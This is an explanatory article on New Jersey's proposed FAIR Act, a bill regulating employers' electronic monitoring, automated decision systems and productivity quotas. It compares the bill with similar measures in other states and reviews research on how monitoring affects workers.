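# New Jersey's FAIR Act: the 2026 bill on AI in the workplace

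## What the bill is and where it stands

The FAIR Act, short for Fair AI Regulations at Work, is a bill before the New Jersey Legislature. It would limit how employers use software to watch and score their workers, and it would keep humans responsible for decisions such as hiring and firing. The Senate version is S-4075 and the Assembly version is A-4981. The bill is still at an early stage. An Assembly committee heard testimony in November 2026 but did not vote.

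The bill had been in committee for more than four months when organized labor began to campaign for it. On September 24, 2026, Charles Wowkanech, president of the New Jersey State AFL-CIO, the state's largest federation of unions, held a press conference outside the Statehouse Annex in Trenton. He spoke on behalf of roughly one million union members, according to the lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *Not Fired by a Robot*. Wowkanech argued that AI has already arrived in New Jersey's workplaces and that a small group of technology billionaires is writing the rules for it. He said the developers collect the rewards while workers bear the risk of an algorithm's mistakes. Gelman expects the line "No one should be fired by a robot" to define the campaign.

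Wowkanech also said that labor is not against AI, and acknowledged that it can make work safer and more productive. The campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ (2026), likewise says that the bill sets ground rules and does not prohibit the technology. The website expands the bill's name slightly differently, as the "Fair AI Regulations Act". The dispute with employers is therefore mostly about what a company must do before it uses such software on its staff, what it must never do with it, and who pays when the software is wrong.

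Laurel Brennan, the federation's secretary-treasurer, joined Wowkanech in announcing its support. Senator Andrew Zwicker and Assemblywoman Heather Simmons, who lead the bill in their respective houses as its prime sponsors, also joined him, as did Senator Shirley Turner, who supports it. All three lawmakers are Democrats. Zwicker is a physicist, and Pizarro (2026) calls him the Legislature's "go-to guy for AI" in *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign*.

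Wowkanech presented the bill as the second step of a larger plan. The first step was an AI training program, due to begin in October 2026. The federation is running it with Rowan College of South Jersey and the state's Department of Labor and Workforce Development, using a grant from the department. Zwicker has a separate bill, S-4458, which would require companies to report job cuts caused by AI and would reward those that retrain workers (Bergeron, 2026, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*).

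### How software comes to judge a worker

In a warehouse, for example, a handheld scanner might direct a worker to each shelf to pick orders and log the time of every scan. Software uses those times to calculate how many items the worker picks per hour and how long the gaps between scans are. It may count a long gap as time off task, whatever the worker was doing. It then compares the hourly figure with a required rate, ranks the worker against colleagues and sends a supervisor a list of the lowest-ranked workers, perhaps with a warning already drafted. After a few warnings, the worker may lose the job.

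Suppose a worker is required to pick 100 items an hour over a seven-hour day, or 700 items. The worker keeps that pace, except for 42 minutes when a conveyor jam stops the work. The day's total is 630, which the software records as 90 an hour, ten percent below the requirement. The scan log and the calculation are both accurate, but neither accounts for the jam. Somebody has to know about it, and have the power to act on it, before the warning goes out.

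Call centers work in much the same way, but the software tracks the length of calls and the pauses between them instead of scans. Gelman, whose field is workers' compensation, says software increasingly sets the pace in logistics and health care too. In hiring, software uses résumés or recorded interviews to rank applicants.

Several terms recur in the debate over the bill, and the warehouse example illustrates most of them. The scanner log is a form of *electronic monitoring*, which means collecting information about workers' activities or communications by technical means rather than by a supervisor's direct observation. A *continuous time-tracking tool* is software that records activity without a break, such as a keystroke logger, which records typing, or an idle-time tracker, which records when a device is in use. The 100 items an hour are a *productivity quota*, an amount or speed of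 work that an employer requires of a worker. An *automated decision system* is software whose score, ranking or recommendation someone uses to make or inform a decision about a person. This includes software that only advises, such as the warehouse program, whose list influences what the supervisor does next. An *adverse action* is a decision that harms a worker or applicant, such as rejection, discipline, a pay cut or dismissal. A *vendor* is a company that develops or sells these tools to employers, few of which build their own.

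### The bill's main parts

Gelman matched the seven points of Wowkanech's speech to sections of the Senate bill as introduced. Before using a monitoring tool or an automated decision system, an employer would need an impact assessment, which is an independent examination of the system's likely effects, and would have to notify workers and their union. The bill would restrict what the system may monitor, which quotas it may enforce, which personal traits it may draw on and where the data may go. A trained person with the authority to overrule the system would have to review its decisions, and workers could see the data and appeal. Public employers would face further duties where AI threatens jobs. Brodner (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* that similar protections would cover people whose public benefits or services depend on an automated decision.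 The bill would also impose penalties, make vendors as well as employers liable, and create a private right of action, which lets affected people sue without waiting for a government agency.

### The campaign's survey figures

To show that the matter is urgent, the campaign cites figures on how many people in the state already work with AI. According to the large print on its website, half of employed New Jerseyans use AI at work, and one third "of New Jerseyans" are required to use it. The paragraph underneath correctly gives both figures as shares of *employed* New Jerseyans, nearly half and nearly a third. New Jersey has about 9.5 million residents, and roughly half hold jobs, so the large print about doubles the number of people required to use AI.

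The federation's launch statement, which Pizarro reprinted, links the "nearly half" figure to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. That article presents the latest results of the National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers-led project. Its leading figure is for the whole country, where 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

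An earlier round of the same project, from the summer of 2025, has figures for New Jersey itself. In that round, 28% of employed adults in the state said their jobs required AI tools, and 41% used AI for work at least weekly, according to NJBIZ's *Rutgers report shows rising AI use*. Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* gives the share whose jobs required AI tools as 44% among people with graduate degrees. Both statewide numbers are a little below the campaign's. The campaign's figures are still plausible, because use may well have grown in the following year and "use AI at work" includes people who do so less than once a week. If "nearly a third" is based on the 28%, though, it is a generous rounding.

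A bigger problem than rounding is that the figures count people who use AI tools in their own work, while the bill is mainly about employers who use software on their workers. The Rutgers count includes an accountant whose firm requires her to use a chatbot, though she may never have had a productivity score. It could miss the warehouse picker with the scanner, who may never have opened a chatbot. The figures show that AI is common in New Jersey's workplaces, but not how many workers the bill would protect.

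The Rutgers findings on attitudes are closer to the bill's subject. Americans are far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use. In a separate poll in October 2026, 43% of New Jerseyans called AI's effect on jobs negative, 14% called it positive, and 35% saw both, according to the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026). They were more positive about AI's effect on their own daily lives, which 30% called positive and 21% negative.

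That poll also helps explain why a workplace bill might appeal to politicians in Trenton. Some 62% of residents oppose building a data center anywhere in the state. But lawmakers who attack data centers risk a fight with the building trades unions, as Pizarro points out, and they also want to be seen protecting jobs. Rules on monitoring and dismissal let them side with workers without taking a position on construction.

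### Progress through the Legislature

The Senate version dates from May 4, 2026, and went to the Senate Labor Committee. The Assembly version followed on May 7 and went to the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The campaign calls the bill the FAIR Act, but the official title of both versions refers to regulating AI-based systems "for electronic monitoring regarding employment and public services." Neither committee had released its version when Gelman wrote on September 27.

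The Assembly committee discussed A-4981 on November 16 but did not vote on it. Brodner reports that the committee advanced the three other bills on AI in business decisions before it that day, which covered insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending. On A-4981, union representatives described harmful working conditions, including "time-off task metrics that measure every minute", and business representatives gave competing testimony. The bill was still with the committee when Brodner's article appeared on November 20. The committee can still bring it back at a later meeting, with or without amendments.

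The committee's chair, Assemblyman Chris Tully, has publicly supported some regulation of AI. In March 2026, when a package of five other AI bills cleared its first committee, he wrote that the spread of generative AI made safeguards "more important than ever", as Trapani (2026) reported for News 12 New Jersey. But those bills covered topics such as companion chatbots and deceptive advertising photos, so support for them is weak evidence of how he would vote on rules for employers.

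The bill still has to clear most of the steps to becoming law. A committee must first release it, which puts it on second reading, the stage before a final vote. A bill that would cost the state money may also have to pass a budget committee. The FAIR Act then needs a majority of all members in each house, 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. Both houses must approve the same text, so they often drop one version and vote on the other. In June 2025, for example, the Senate substituted an Assembly bill for its own S4660. According to the legislative tracker Open States, the Assembly bill went from introduction to the governor's approval in four days, with no floor votes against it in either house.

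If the second house amends a bill, the first must agree to the changes. This happened in May 2026 to A4075, an unrelated bill with a similar number (LegiPlex, *New Jersey Assembly Bill A4075*). A Senate committee amended it, the full Senate passed it by 23 to 10, and it went back to the Assembly for concurrence. A bill as long and contested as the FAIR Act is more likely to follow this route than the four-day one.

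In the last step, Governor Mikie Sherrill could sign the bill, veto it or return it with recommended changes. Gelman does not list Sherrill among the people at the September press conference, but that is little evidence of the governor's view of the bill.

The Legislature has until January 11, 2028, to pass the FAIR Act. New Jersey's legislative sessions last two years and end on the second Tuesday of January, and the current one began on January 13, 2026. A bill that has not passed by the end of the session dies, but its sponsors can reintroduce it under a new number. An earlier bill to regulate automated hiring tools reached a Senate committee on March 3, 2022, never got to the other house, and died on January 8, 2024, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S1926*. The "New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act" also died but was reintroduced on the first day of the current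 session, as LegiScan's *NJ S1840* records. It went to the Senate Labor Committee, which also has the FAIR Act.

Most bills in Trenton fail. In the 2024–25 session, members introduced 12,136 bills and completed 708, or about 6%, according to LegiScan's *New Jersey Legislature*. In earlier sessions back to 2010, the share was between 4% and 8%. These percentages somewhat understate the chances of a bill like this one, because a proposal with a version in each house counts as two bills but can produce only one law. The FAIR Act also has the support of a million-member federation, which few bills have, and its two versions rank second and third among the New Jersey bills that LegiScan's users monitor most. Employers' lawyers may account for much of that attention. Union backing was recently enough in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed workplace-AI bills six days after the Trenton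 launch, according to their sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

The bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, Gelman notes. If the governor signed it before the end of 2026, its rules would begin to apply in mid-2028. If he or she signed it in the last days of the session, they would begin to apply in the summer of 2029.

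## What employers could not monitor

Brodner notes that the FAIR Act would not ban workplace surveillance outright. After meeting the bill's rules on assessment and notice, a warehouse could keep its scanners, a call center could keep recording calls, and an office could log what staff type on company computers. The bill would put certain times, places and devices off limits and restrict what employers may do with some of the data.

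That would still be a real change, because employers face fairly few limits today. The main federal law on the subject, the Wiretap Act, generally prohibits intercepting calls and electronic messages without one party's consent, with some exceptions for ordinary business purposes such as quality control. It does not apply to tools that don't intercept communications, such as tracking devices, according to *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

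A 2021 New Jersey law requires employers to give written notice before using a tracking device in a vehicle that an employee uses (LegiScan, *NJ S978*). The law covers only devices with the "sole purpose" of tracking movement, so a work phone with a location app probably falls outside it. State and local government employers are exempt.

Much depends on how the FAIR Act words its prohibitions. Massachusetts's S.35, *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025), and New York Assembly bill A8328 help to show why, since both cover much of the same ground in different words.

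### Times, places and devices

According to Gelman, section 2(d) would bar employers from electronically monitoring people outside working time, including during leave and meal or rest breaks. The union campaign, FAIR Act NJ, describes this protection more narrowly, promising that a company "can't spy on you when you're off the clock" through AI systems on a worker's devices. Gelman's account doesn't limit 2(d) to AI, so the ban would probably also cover ordinary cameras and GPS trackers.

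Read literally, the rule on breaks would make it illegal for a shop's security cameras to film a cashier eating lunch at the end of the counter, but the shop could hardly switch its cameras off at lunchtime. Lawmakers could write an exception for general security cameras, or they could restrict monitoring by place instead of by time. The Massachusetts and New York bills restrict it by place, banning audio and video monitoring of break rooms, cafeterias and lounges.

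Section 2(e) would bar employers from requiring monitoring software on a worker's personal phone, car or computer. Section 2(g) would bar surveillance of a worker's home or personal vehicle. If a home health aide drives her own car between patients, for example, her agency could not make her install a tracker in it or mount a camera on the dashboard. The agency could probably give her a company phone that records her location during her shift, although a lawyer might argue that tracking a phone inside the car is surveillance of the car.

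The bill would also bar employers from using monitoring tools to interfere with union activity, Brodner reports. Federal law already protects organizing, but constant monitoring can discourage it without any direct threat. GAO writes in a summary of its findings that organizing feels risky when workers fear their employer is tracking every move.

Interference could be hard to prove. A company might put a camera on its loading dock to prevent theft, and the camera would also record which workers stop to talk to a union organizer. The New York bill would prohibit monitoring "in order to" identify or punish workers who engage in protected activity, so the employer's purpose would decide the case. The bill goes further for pay systems that adjust wages automatically, covering monitoring "with the effect of" feeding such a system. If the New Jersey rule also depends on purpose, the loading-dock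 camera would be legal until the company used the footage against the union.

### Discipline based on time tracking

The rule on continuous time-tracking tools is different because it would let employers collect the data. According to Brodner, it would bar them from taking adverse action based "solely" on what a keystroke logger or similar tool records.

The word "solely" would leave employers considerable discretion. A manager could not dismiss a worker only because a report showed 42 idle minutes. If the manager also cited a customer's complaint or the worker's attitude, however, the time-tracking data would no longer be the only basis. A court would have to decide how substantial the additional reason must be. The bill's separate rules on human oversight may apply to some of these decisions.

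A bill before the Massachusetts Legislature, S.35, is stricter. It would ban adverse action based on time-tracking data except in cases of "egregious misconduct", which roughly means deliberate or grossly negligent conduct that endangers people or causes serious damage. It would also stop employers from relying "primarily" on monitoring data of any kind when they hire, promote, discipline or set pay. The New York bill would prohibit relying "solely" on monitoring data for such decisions, but it covers all such data, not only time tracking.

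Even the Massachusetts version has a loophole, as the warehouse example shows. S.35 defines a time-tracking tool as one that continuously measures the periods in a day when a worker is or is not doing an activity. The 42-minute gap in the scan log fits that definition, but the day's total of 630 items does not, even though the total is low only because of the gap. An employer who could not punish the worker for the idle time might still do so for the low total, unless the rules on productivity quotas prevented it.

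### Banning practices or permitting purposes

Lawmakers can restrict monitoring either by banning specific practices or by allowing employers to monitor only for listed purposes.

New Jersey's bill appears to limit monitoring by listing what is banned. The limits that Gelman and Brodner describe are all prohibitions, and neither mentions a list of permitted purposes. The Massachusetts and New York bills start with permitted purposes, then prohibit some monitoring even for those purposes.

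New York's A8328 allows an employer to collect data with a monitoring tool only if the tool is primarily intended to enable a worker to do an essential part of the job, ensure quality, periodically assess performance, comply with the law, protect health, safety or security, or administer wages and benefits. The state's labor department could add other purposes. The tool must also be strictly necessary and the least invasive one that could reasonably achieve its purpose, and it must cover the fewest workers and collect the least data necessary. S.35 has nearly the same list of purposes and similar limits.

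The two approaches differ most in how they treat new products. Suppose a vendor sells software that predicts from typing patterns which employees are about to quit. If an employer runs it on company computers during working hours, none of the New Jersey prohibitions on time, place or device applies. The bill's ban on inferring traits unrelated to job performance might cover it, but that is debatable. Under the Massachusetts bill, the employer would need a permitted purpose, and predicting resignations does not clearly fit any of them.

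Even with a list of permitted purposes, employers could justify a great deal of productivity tracking as "ensuring the quality of goods and services" or as periodic assessment. Massachusetts defines a periodic assessment as one that covers at least a full calendar day, so an employer who wanted to rate workers minute by minute would need another justification. The New York bill's list of purposes has no such minimum.

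Limiting monitoring to permitted purposes also requires more of employers. A restaurant with one camera over its cash register would have to be ready to explain why no less invasive method would work. S.35 would require the restaurant to give that explanation in a written notice and get written consent from everyone it monitors. A list of bans is easier to follow because the owner can check whether it includes the camera.

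California's newest laws also ban only narrow kinds of monitoring. AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotional states or collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). It has exemptions, including one for industries subject to federal law or contracts, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026).

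Neither Gelman nor Brodner mentions a specific ban on bathroom monitoring or emotion recognition in the FAIR Act. The break rule might protect a worker who uses the bathroom during a rest break, but a worker who goes at another time is still on duty. The Massachusetts and New York bills would ban audio and video monitoring of bathrooms and stop employers from recording how often workers use them. Both would also ban monitoring tools that use emotion recognition. New Jersey could add these bans without changing its overall approach.

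More than 350 state bills in 2025 dealt with technology at work, according to a UC Berkeley Labor Center analysis that the trade publication PYMNTS reported. In Congress, a Senate bill introduced in June 2026 and now in committee would prohibit some kinds of worker surveillance and require employers to disclose others, according to LegiScan's *US SB4831* (2026).

### Four hard cases

**An injured worker on leave.** A warehouse worker hurts his back and goes on leave with workers' compensation benefits. His employer doubts the injury and hires an investigator, who films him carrying groceries. Gelman points out that 2(d) bars electronic monitoring "or other surveillance" of an employee on leave, including by third parties acting for the employer. Read literally, 2(d) would make the filming illegal and might even stop the investigator from watching without a camera.

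Gelman considers the question open, because the bill as introduced does not specifically address disputed compensation claims or name insurance carriers. A self-insured employer, which pays claims out of its own funds, would arguably have to stop such filming, but an insurer that hired the same investigator might not. Workers with the same injury could have different protection depending on how their employers pay for claims.

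Employers could reasonably complain if they lost a way to check claims they suspect are false. Workers could reply that a minute of video is weak evidence of whether someone can lift boxes for eight hours. The New York bill exempts evidence of criminal activity from its prohibitions if the employer independently corroborates it, which might cover a fraudulent claim. But an investigator has to start filming before anyone knows what the film will show, so it is unclear whether exempting the evidence would also make the filming legal.

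Suppose a remote worker handles customers' bank details at her kitchen table. Her employer requires software that takes a webcam photo every ten minutes to check that nobody else can see the screen. The photos also show the kitchen and sometimes her children. This looks like the kind of home surveillance that 2(g) would prohibit, although the employer's concern about customer data is legitimate.

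S.35 would ban audio and video monitoring of a workplace in an employee's home, and Gelman's summary of the provision contains no exception. The New York bill would allow such monitoring when it is "strictly necessary" to protect health and safety, to verify the security of company or client data, or for a similarly compelling purpose. Monitoring an employee who handles bank details might qualify, but a camera that only checks whether she is at her desk probably would not.

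An ordinary video meeting is a harder case for a strict ban. The camera shows an employee's kitchen, but the purpose is conversation, and most people would not call it surveillance. Whether it is surveillance becomes less clear if the company records the meeting and later reviews who looked distracted. Software that logs keystrokes or takes screenshots on her company laptop seems to fall outside 2(g), because it records her work and not her home.

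If a repair technician takes a company phone home overnight and its location app runs all evening, the employer is monitoring someone who is off duty, even if no manager looks at the location data. The off-duty rule would apply, but the personal-device rule would not, because the phone belongs to the company.

The simplest remedy is to turn tracking off when the shift ends. The New York bill would require employers to disable location tracking outside the times and activities necessary for essential job functions. Massachusetts would allow it only during work hours and for essential job functions. Neither rule fits a lost phone well. If the technician leaves it on a train at nine in the evening, both the technician and the company may want to locate it, and a sensible exception could let the technician ask for that. If the technician is on call, the definition of "off duty" would decide whether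 the company could track the phone while the technician waits at home for a job.

Many companies require staff to confirm each login with an app on their own phones, which makes a stolen password less useful to an attacker. Whether 2(e) would prohibit this requirement depends on what counts as monitoring software. An app that only generates a code reveals little about the worker, much less than one that also reports the phone's location at every login.

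The Massachusetts bill would prohibit employers from requiring apps on personal devices that "collect or transmit employee data". It defines employee data so broadly that the ban might cover even a simple login app. New York's A8328 has similar wording but exempts monitoring that is strictly necessary for essential job functions. Another New York bill, A704, lists what "monitor" includes, such as tracking mouse movements, keystrokes, browsing history and location (Smith & Moses, *An Act to amend the labor law*, 2025). Under that definition, a login code generator would probably not count as monitoring, but an app that sends location data would.

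A704 would also stop employers from *requesting* that employees install monitoring programs on devices they use to work from home. The New Jersey provision, as Gelman describes it, would stop employers from requiring them. That would still let workers choose to have company email on their own phones, but it could also let employers pressure them to volunteer. Employers can solve the login problem cheaply by handing out small security keys that plug into a computer.

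### What happens to the data

According to Gelman, section 5 would restrict the sale or sharing of legally collected data, require notice of a data breach within 48 hours, and make employers and vendors "jointly and severally liable" for resulting losses.

Without the limit on sale, a vendor could sell productivity scores to other companies, and a low score at one warehouse might follow a worker to the next. Sharing is harder to restrict, because few employers handle all their data themselves. A time clock may send its records to a payroll company, and a monitoring vendor may store scan logs on rented servers. The Massachusetts and New York bills both ban transfers of monitoring data to any other entity, with exceptions for legal requirements and for audits or assessments. Read literally, those bans could stop an employer from sending hours worked to a payroll company, though S.35 elsewhere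 assumes that vendors will hold some of the data. New Jersey's drafters would need to address such routine transfers clearly.

Forty-eight hours is a short time to investigate a breach. A company that discovered one on Friday evening would have to notify people by Sunday evening, perhaps before it knew whose records the intruder had copied. Early notice lets workers change passwords or freeze their credit sooner, but it may be incomplete. It also matters a lot whether the period starts with the breach or with its discovery. Intruders can go unnoticed for weeks, so a deadline that started with the breach would often pass before the employer knew of the intrusion.

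Joint and several liability means that a worker could recover the whole loss from either the employer or the vendor, however they share the blame. If a breach at a vendor cost 400 workers $500 each and the vendor was 90% at fault, the workers could collect all $200,000 from the employer, which would then have to recover $180,000 from the vendor. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the employer would bear that cost. Workers would not have to work out who was responsible, and employers would have a reason to choose vendors carefully and require them to carry insurance.

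Old monitoring data can leak, but a worker may need it to challenge a decision. Without the scan log, the warehouse worker could not show that the low total came from a 42-minute stoppage. The New York bill would require employers to destroy monitoring data once they have achieved its original purpose or the employment ends, unless the worker agrees in writing to its retention. That could erase a dismissed worker's evidence. Two clauses of S.35 are in tension, since one requires deletion once the purpose is achieved and the other requires employers to keep records for three years. Gelman's summary of the New Jersey bill's data rules mentions no retention period.

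### How common monitoring is

Computer monitoring at work is older than the current debate about AI. In 1984, the National Association of Working Women estimated that employers monitored 20% of clerical employees by computer, according to *The connected workplace*. A later report, *The Electronic Supervisor*, estimated that roughly 25% to 35% of workers were under computerized surveillance. It warned of pressure on workers with little training or job security, and on those whose pay depended on these measurements.

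GAO reports that surveillance has become more widespread as remote work has grown and the available tools have multiplied, but this doesn't show how common it is now. PYMNTS lists logistics, gig work, hospitality, grocery stores, health care and call centers among the sectors where electronic monitoring and software-based management have spread widely. GAO's first report on the subject, from 2024, summarized 217 public comments. These comments can show what people experience and worry about, but not how many workers are under surveillance, because people with strong views are more likely to write in.

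### Safety, stress and performance

Employers have good reasons for some monitoring. Cameras can deter theft and violence, and network logs can reveal an intruder. Trade association representatives told GAO that monitoring can reduce workers' fear of violence and reassure people who work alone in remote places. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021), a review of research since the 1980s, lists higher productivity and better resource planning among the possible benefits, and stress and lower job satisfaction among the drawbacks.

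For its 2025 report, GAO reviewed 122 studies and interviewed people at 11 organizations: two trade associations, three advocacy groups and six research organizations. Thirty-six of the studies covered physical health and safety. Thirteen found that monitoring tools can alert workers to possible health and safety problems, and 13 found that the tools can reduce the risk of injury. In one of them, wristband sensors identified unsafe behavior among construction workers. Four studies found that surveillance increased the risk of injury, and three found that it contributed to fatigue.

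These counts combine tools with different purposes, so they do not show that monitoring is usually good for workers' health. A wristband that warns of danger may prevent an injury, while software that pushes a delivery driver to keep to an unrealistic schedule may cause one. Seven of the 11 organizations told GAO that productivity monitoring can raise the risk of injury by pushing people to work faster. The FAIR Act would let employers use the wristband during working hours.

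The mental health findings are mostly negative. Of 38 studies on the subject, eight found that constant surveillance harmed workers' mental health, and six found harm when employers were not open about what they collected. Two found that workers felt safer when employers used monitoring for safety. One study found higher rates of depression among gig workers whose platforms tracked them constantly, though other features of gig work, such as unstable income, might also contribute.

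The evidence on performance is more divided. According to *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digitally managed work, meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) link electronic monitoring to lower job satisfaction and higher stress, while the evidence for better performance is limited and depends on the context. Some individual studies are more favorable. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. They linked both monitoring meant to help employees develop and monitoring meant to prevent misconduct to better job performance. Self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do the job, accounted for part of the link.

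That study covered 223 employees and did not assign monitoring at random, so it cannot establish whether the monitoring caused the improvement. Well-run companies might both monitor more and have better-performing staff. Experiments can address this problem, and *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* (2024) reports one in which people completed significantly more of a task when someone monitored them. It also cites other research in which monitoring by supervisors reduced workers' sense of autonomy, creativity and willingness to share knowledge.

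These results can all be true because a worker can do more of a measured task without doing the job well. Four of the organizations GAO interviewed said that productivity measures can miss part of a worker's job, such as research, reading or helping a colleague. Trade association representatives, speaking for employers, told GAO that most surveillance tools were designed for safety and security and could measure productivity poorly, which is an argument for the FAIR Act's limit on time-tracking data.

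Trust depends partly on whether a person or an algorithm does the monitoring. *The algorithmic management paradox* cites experiments in which algorithmic surveillance reduced people's sense of autonomy and increased resistance more than equivalent human surveillance did, especially when its purpose was to judge them rather than help them improve. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Yost and colleagues in which electronic surveillance provoked a desire to resist, which was associated with stronger intentions to engage in counterproductive behavior at work. Intentions are weaker evidence than conduct, but they suggest that monitoring could reduce some of the effort it was meant to secure.

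*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* suggests that openness about the rules may reduce the resistance, and the FAIR Act's notice requirement could help. The bill would do less about the harm that GAO's eight studies link to constant surveillance. Its time-tracking rule would limit how employers could use the data to punish workers, but the software could still record a worker for the whole shift.

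## Productivity quotas set or enforced by software

The bill would limit productivity quotas in two ways. According to Gelman, Section 2(h) would prohibit quotas likely to contribute significantly to harming workers' health and safety. Section 6(d) would bar employers from taking adverse action against a worker over a quota they had not disclosed to the worker in advance. The two rules would apply independently, so disclosing a dangerous quota would not make it legal.

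Neither rule would do much for the warehouse worker whose total fell to 630 items because a conveyor jammed. The worker knew about the rate of 100 items an hour, and nothing suggests that it was dangerous. The two quota rules would let an employer dismiss someone for missing a safe quota that it had disclosed, although FAIR Act NJ tells workers that "you shouldn't lose your job because AI says you didn't work fast enough". The warehouse worker would have to rely on the bill's separate rules on human oversight.

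### How software measures speed

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes in detail how such a system worked in Amazon's warehouses in 2023 and 2024. The majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote the report under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. Amazon disputes much of it.

According to the report, Amazon measured the "rate" of workers at computer workstations, meaning their tasks per hour, and their "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. It also counted "time off task" and the similar "unknown idle time", which cover periods when a worker is inactive without a reason the company accepts. A ten-minute absence from the station can therefore count against a worker several times, because it lowers the hourly rate, lengthens the average time between scans and may add ten minutes of idle time.

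One worker told the Senate staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over his whole shift, including any time he spent stretching, using the restroom or dealing with a broken machine. If he spent five minutes of an hour in the restroom, he would have to scan an item about every 12 seconds for the rest of that hour to keep that average.

Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods away and 450 for picking them. Some reported having to seal 600 small packages an hour in a machine, or one every six seconds. The Senate HELP Committee found that when workers could not keep up, automated systems started disciplinary procedures that escalated, eventually to dismissal.

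Call center software can measure more than speed. At a hearing described by the New York State Senate (2026), the Communications Workers of America said that AI tools often monitor the flow of its members' calls, analyze their tone and give them feedback in real time, and that workers found this stressful. A minimum score for tone is not clearly an amount or speed of work, so 2(h) might not cover it. The disclosure rule may be broader, since Brodner describes it as applying to "quotas or performance standards".

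The union testimony at the Assembly committee's November hearing about time-off-task metrics is good evidence of members' complaints, but it can't show how many employers use these metrics.

It is also unclear whether a limit on idle time counts as a quota. An employer that allows 30 idle minutes a shift in effect requires activity for the rest of the shift, but a definition that refers only to a number of tasks would not cover such a limit. The worker's main protection would then be the bill's ban on punishing people solely because of continuous time-tracking data.

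### Whether a formula discloses a quota

A fixed quota is simple to disclose, but software can also recalculate a quota every week. In an invented example, eight pickers in one warehouse average 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 112 and 118 items an hour in the first week. Four miss a disclosed quota of 100. In the second week everyone picks five more items an hour, and only three miss it.

Now suppose the employer sets each week's standard at the level that the fastest quarter of pickers all reached the week before. The two fastest pickers both reached at least 112, so 112 becomes the standard for the second week. Everyone again speeds up by five items, which takes the third-fastest picker from 106 to 111, one item short. Six of the eight miss the standard even though all of them worked faster. The standard for the third week then rises to 117, so a picker could keep improving and still miss the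 standard every week.

If the employer explained this formula when it hired the pickers, it could argue that it had disclosed the quota. The pickers could reply that they knew the formula but not the number, because they could not see their colleagues' scan logs. If the employer posted the number, 112, on Monday morning, that would probably settle the dispute for that week. But if the quota depended on the fastest quarter of pickers in the *same* week, nobody could know it until the week was over, and the employer could hardly claim to have disclosed it in advance.

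Amazon described a moving standard in its reply to the Senate report, writing that it bases expectations on what a site's team is "actually accomplishing in any given week", adjusted for factors such as the season. It added that the vast majority of workers meet those expectations, so its standard must be far lower than the pace of the fastest quarter of workers. In the invented warehouse, a standard that all but the slowest picker met in the first week would be 90, and it would still rise as the team sped up.

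Other bills are more specific about what an employer must disclose. Massachusetts bill S.35 would bar adverse action when an employer uses monitoring data to measure someone against a standard it has not "previously, clearly, and unmistakably disclosed". It would also require employers to explain how they use monitoring data to set productivity standards. A separate New Jersey warehouse bill would require a quota to include the number of tasks and the period for completing them, according to BillTrack50's *S1435* (2026). A formula alone would probably not meet that requirement.

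An employer may also deny that it has quotas. Amazon has done so repeatedly, though it described "target performance expectations" in a 2020 letter to members of Congress. The Senate HELP Committee considers the difference only a matter of wording. If the FAIR Act defined a quota as a fixed number, a company whose targets changed every week might avoid both rules.

Even workers who know their quota may not know whether they are meeting it. Some Amazon workers could see their current rate on a screen, but others told the Senate staff that they sometimes learned from managers days or weeks later that they had fallen behind.

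### What would make a quota unlawful

The safety rule is harder to apply because it depends on a prediction about harm. Gelman and Brodner also describe it slightly differently. Gelman writes that the quota must be likely to "contribute significantly" to harm, so it could be one of several causes and the harm could be fairly minor. Brodner writes of quotas likely to "significantly harm" health and safety, which suggests that the injury must be serious. Gelman's phrase is probably closer to the bill's wording because he goes through the bill section by section.

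"Likely" could refer to the risk to one worker or to the workforce as a whole. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new quota raises injuries from 6 to 9 a year for every 100 workers in a warehouse that employs 200. Each worker would have only about a 9% chance of injury in a year, so harm to any particular person is unlikely, but the warehouse would have six more injuries a year on average. A court that considered the whole workforce would be much more likely to find the quota illegal than one that considered only the worker who sued.

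A pace that is safe for most workers may injure someone who is older or has a bad back. If the rule protects only a typical worker, that person would have to seek an individual accommodation, but if it protects everyone the quota applies to, an employer might need several quotas for the same job.

In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the plaintiff must prove that their claim is more likely true than not, and neither Gelman nor Brodner mentions a different rule for 2(h). A worker would therefore probably need the employer's injury records, and perhaps an expert to interpret them. Gelman expects the bill's notices and impact assessments to help in disputed workers' compensation claims, where a record of what the system demanded of a worker could become important evidence of causation. That record could also support a claim that the quota itself was illegal.

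Lawmakers could make proof easier by shifting the burden to employers, for example by requiring an employer whose injury rate is well above its industry's average to show that its quota was safe. Employers would object that a high injury rate can have many causes, and the dispute over Amazon suggests that this objection has some merit.

### Pace and injury at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, according to the Senate HELP Committee. In each of the previous seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider partly because Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that their injuries raise the industry average.

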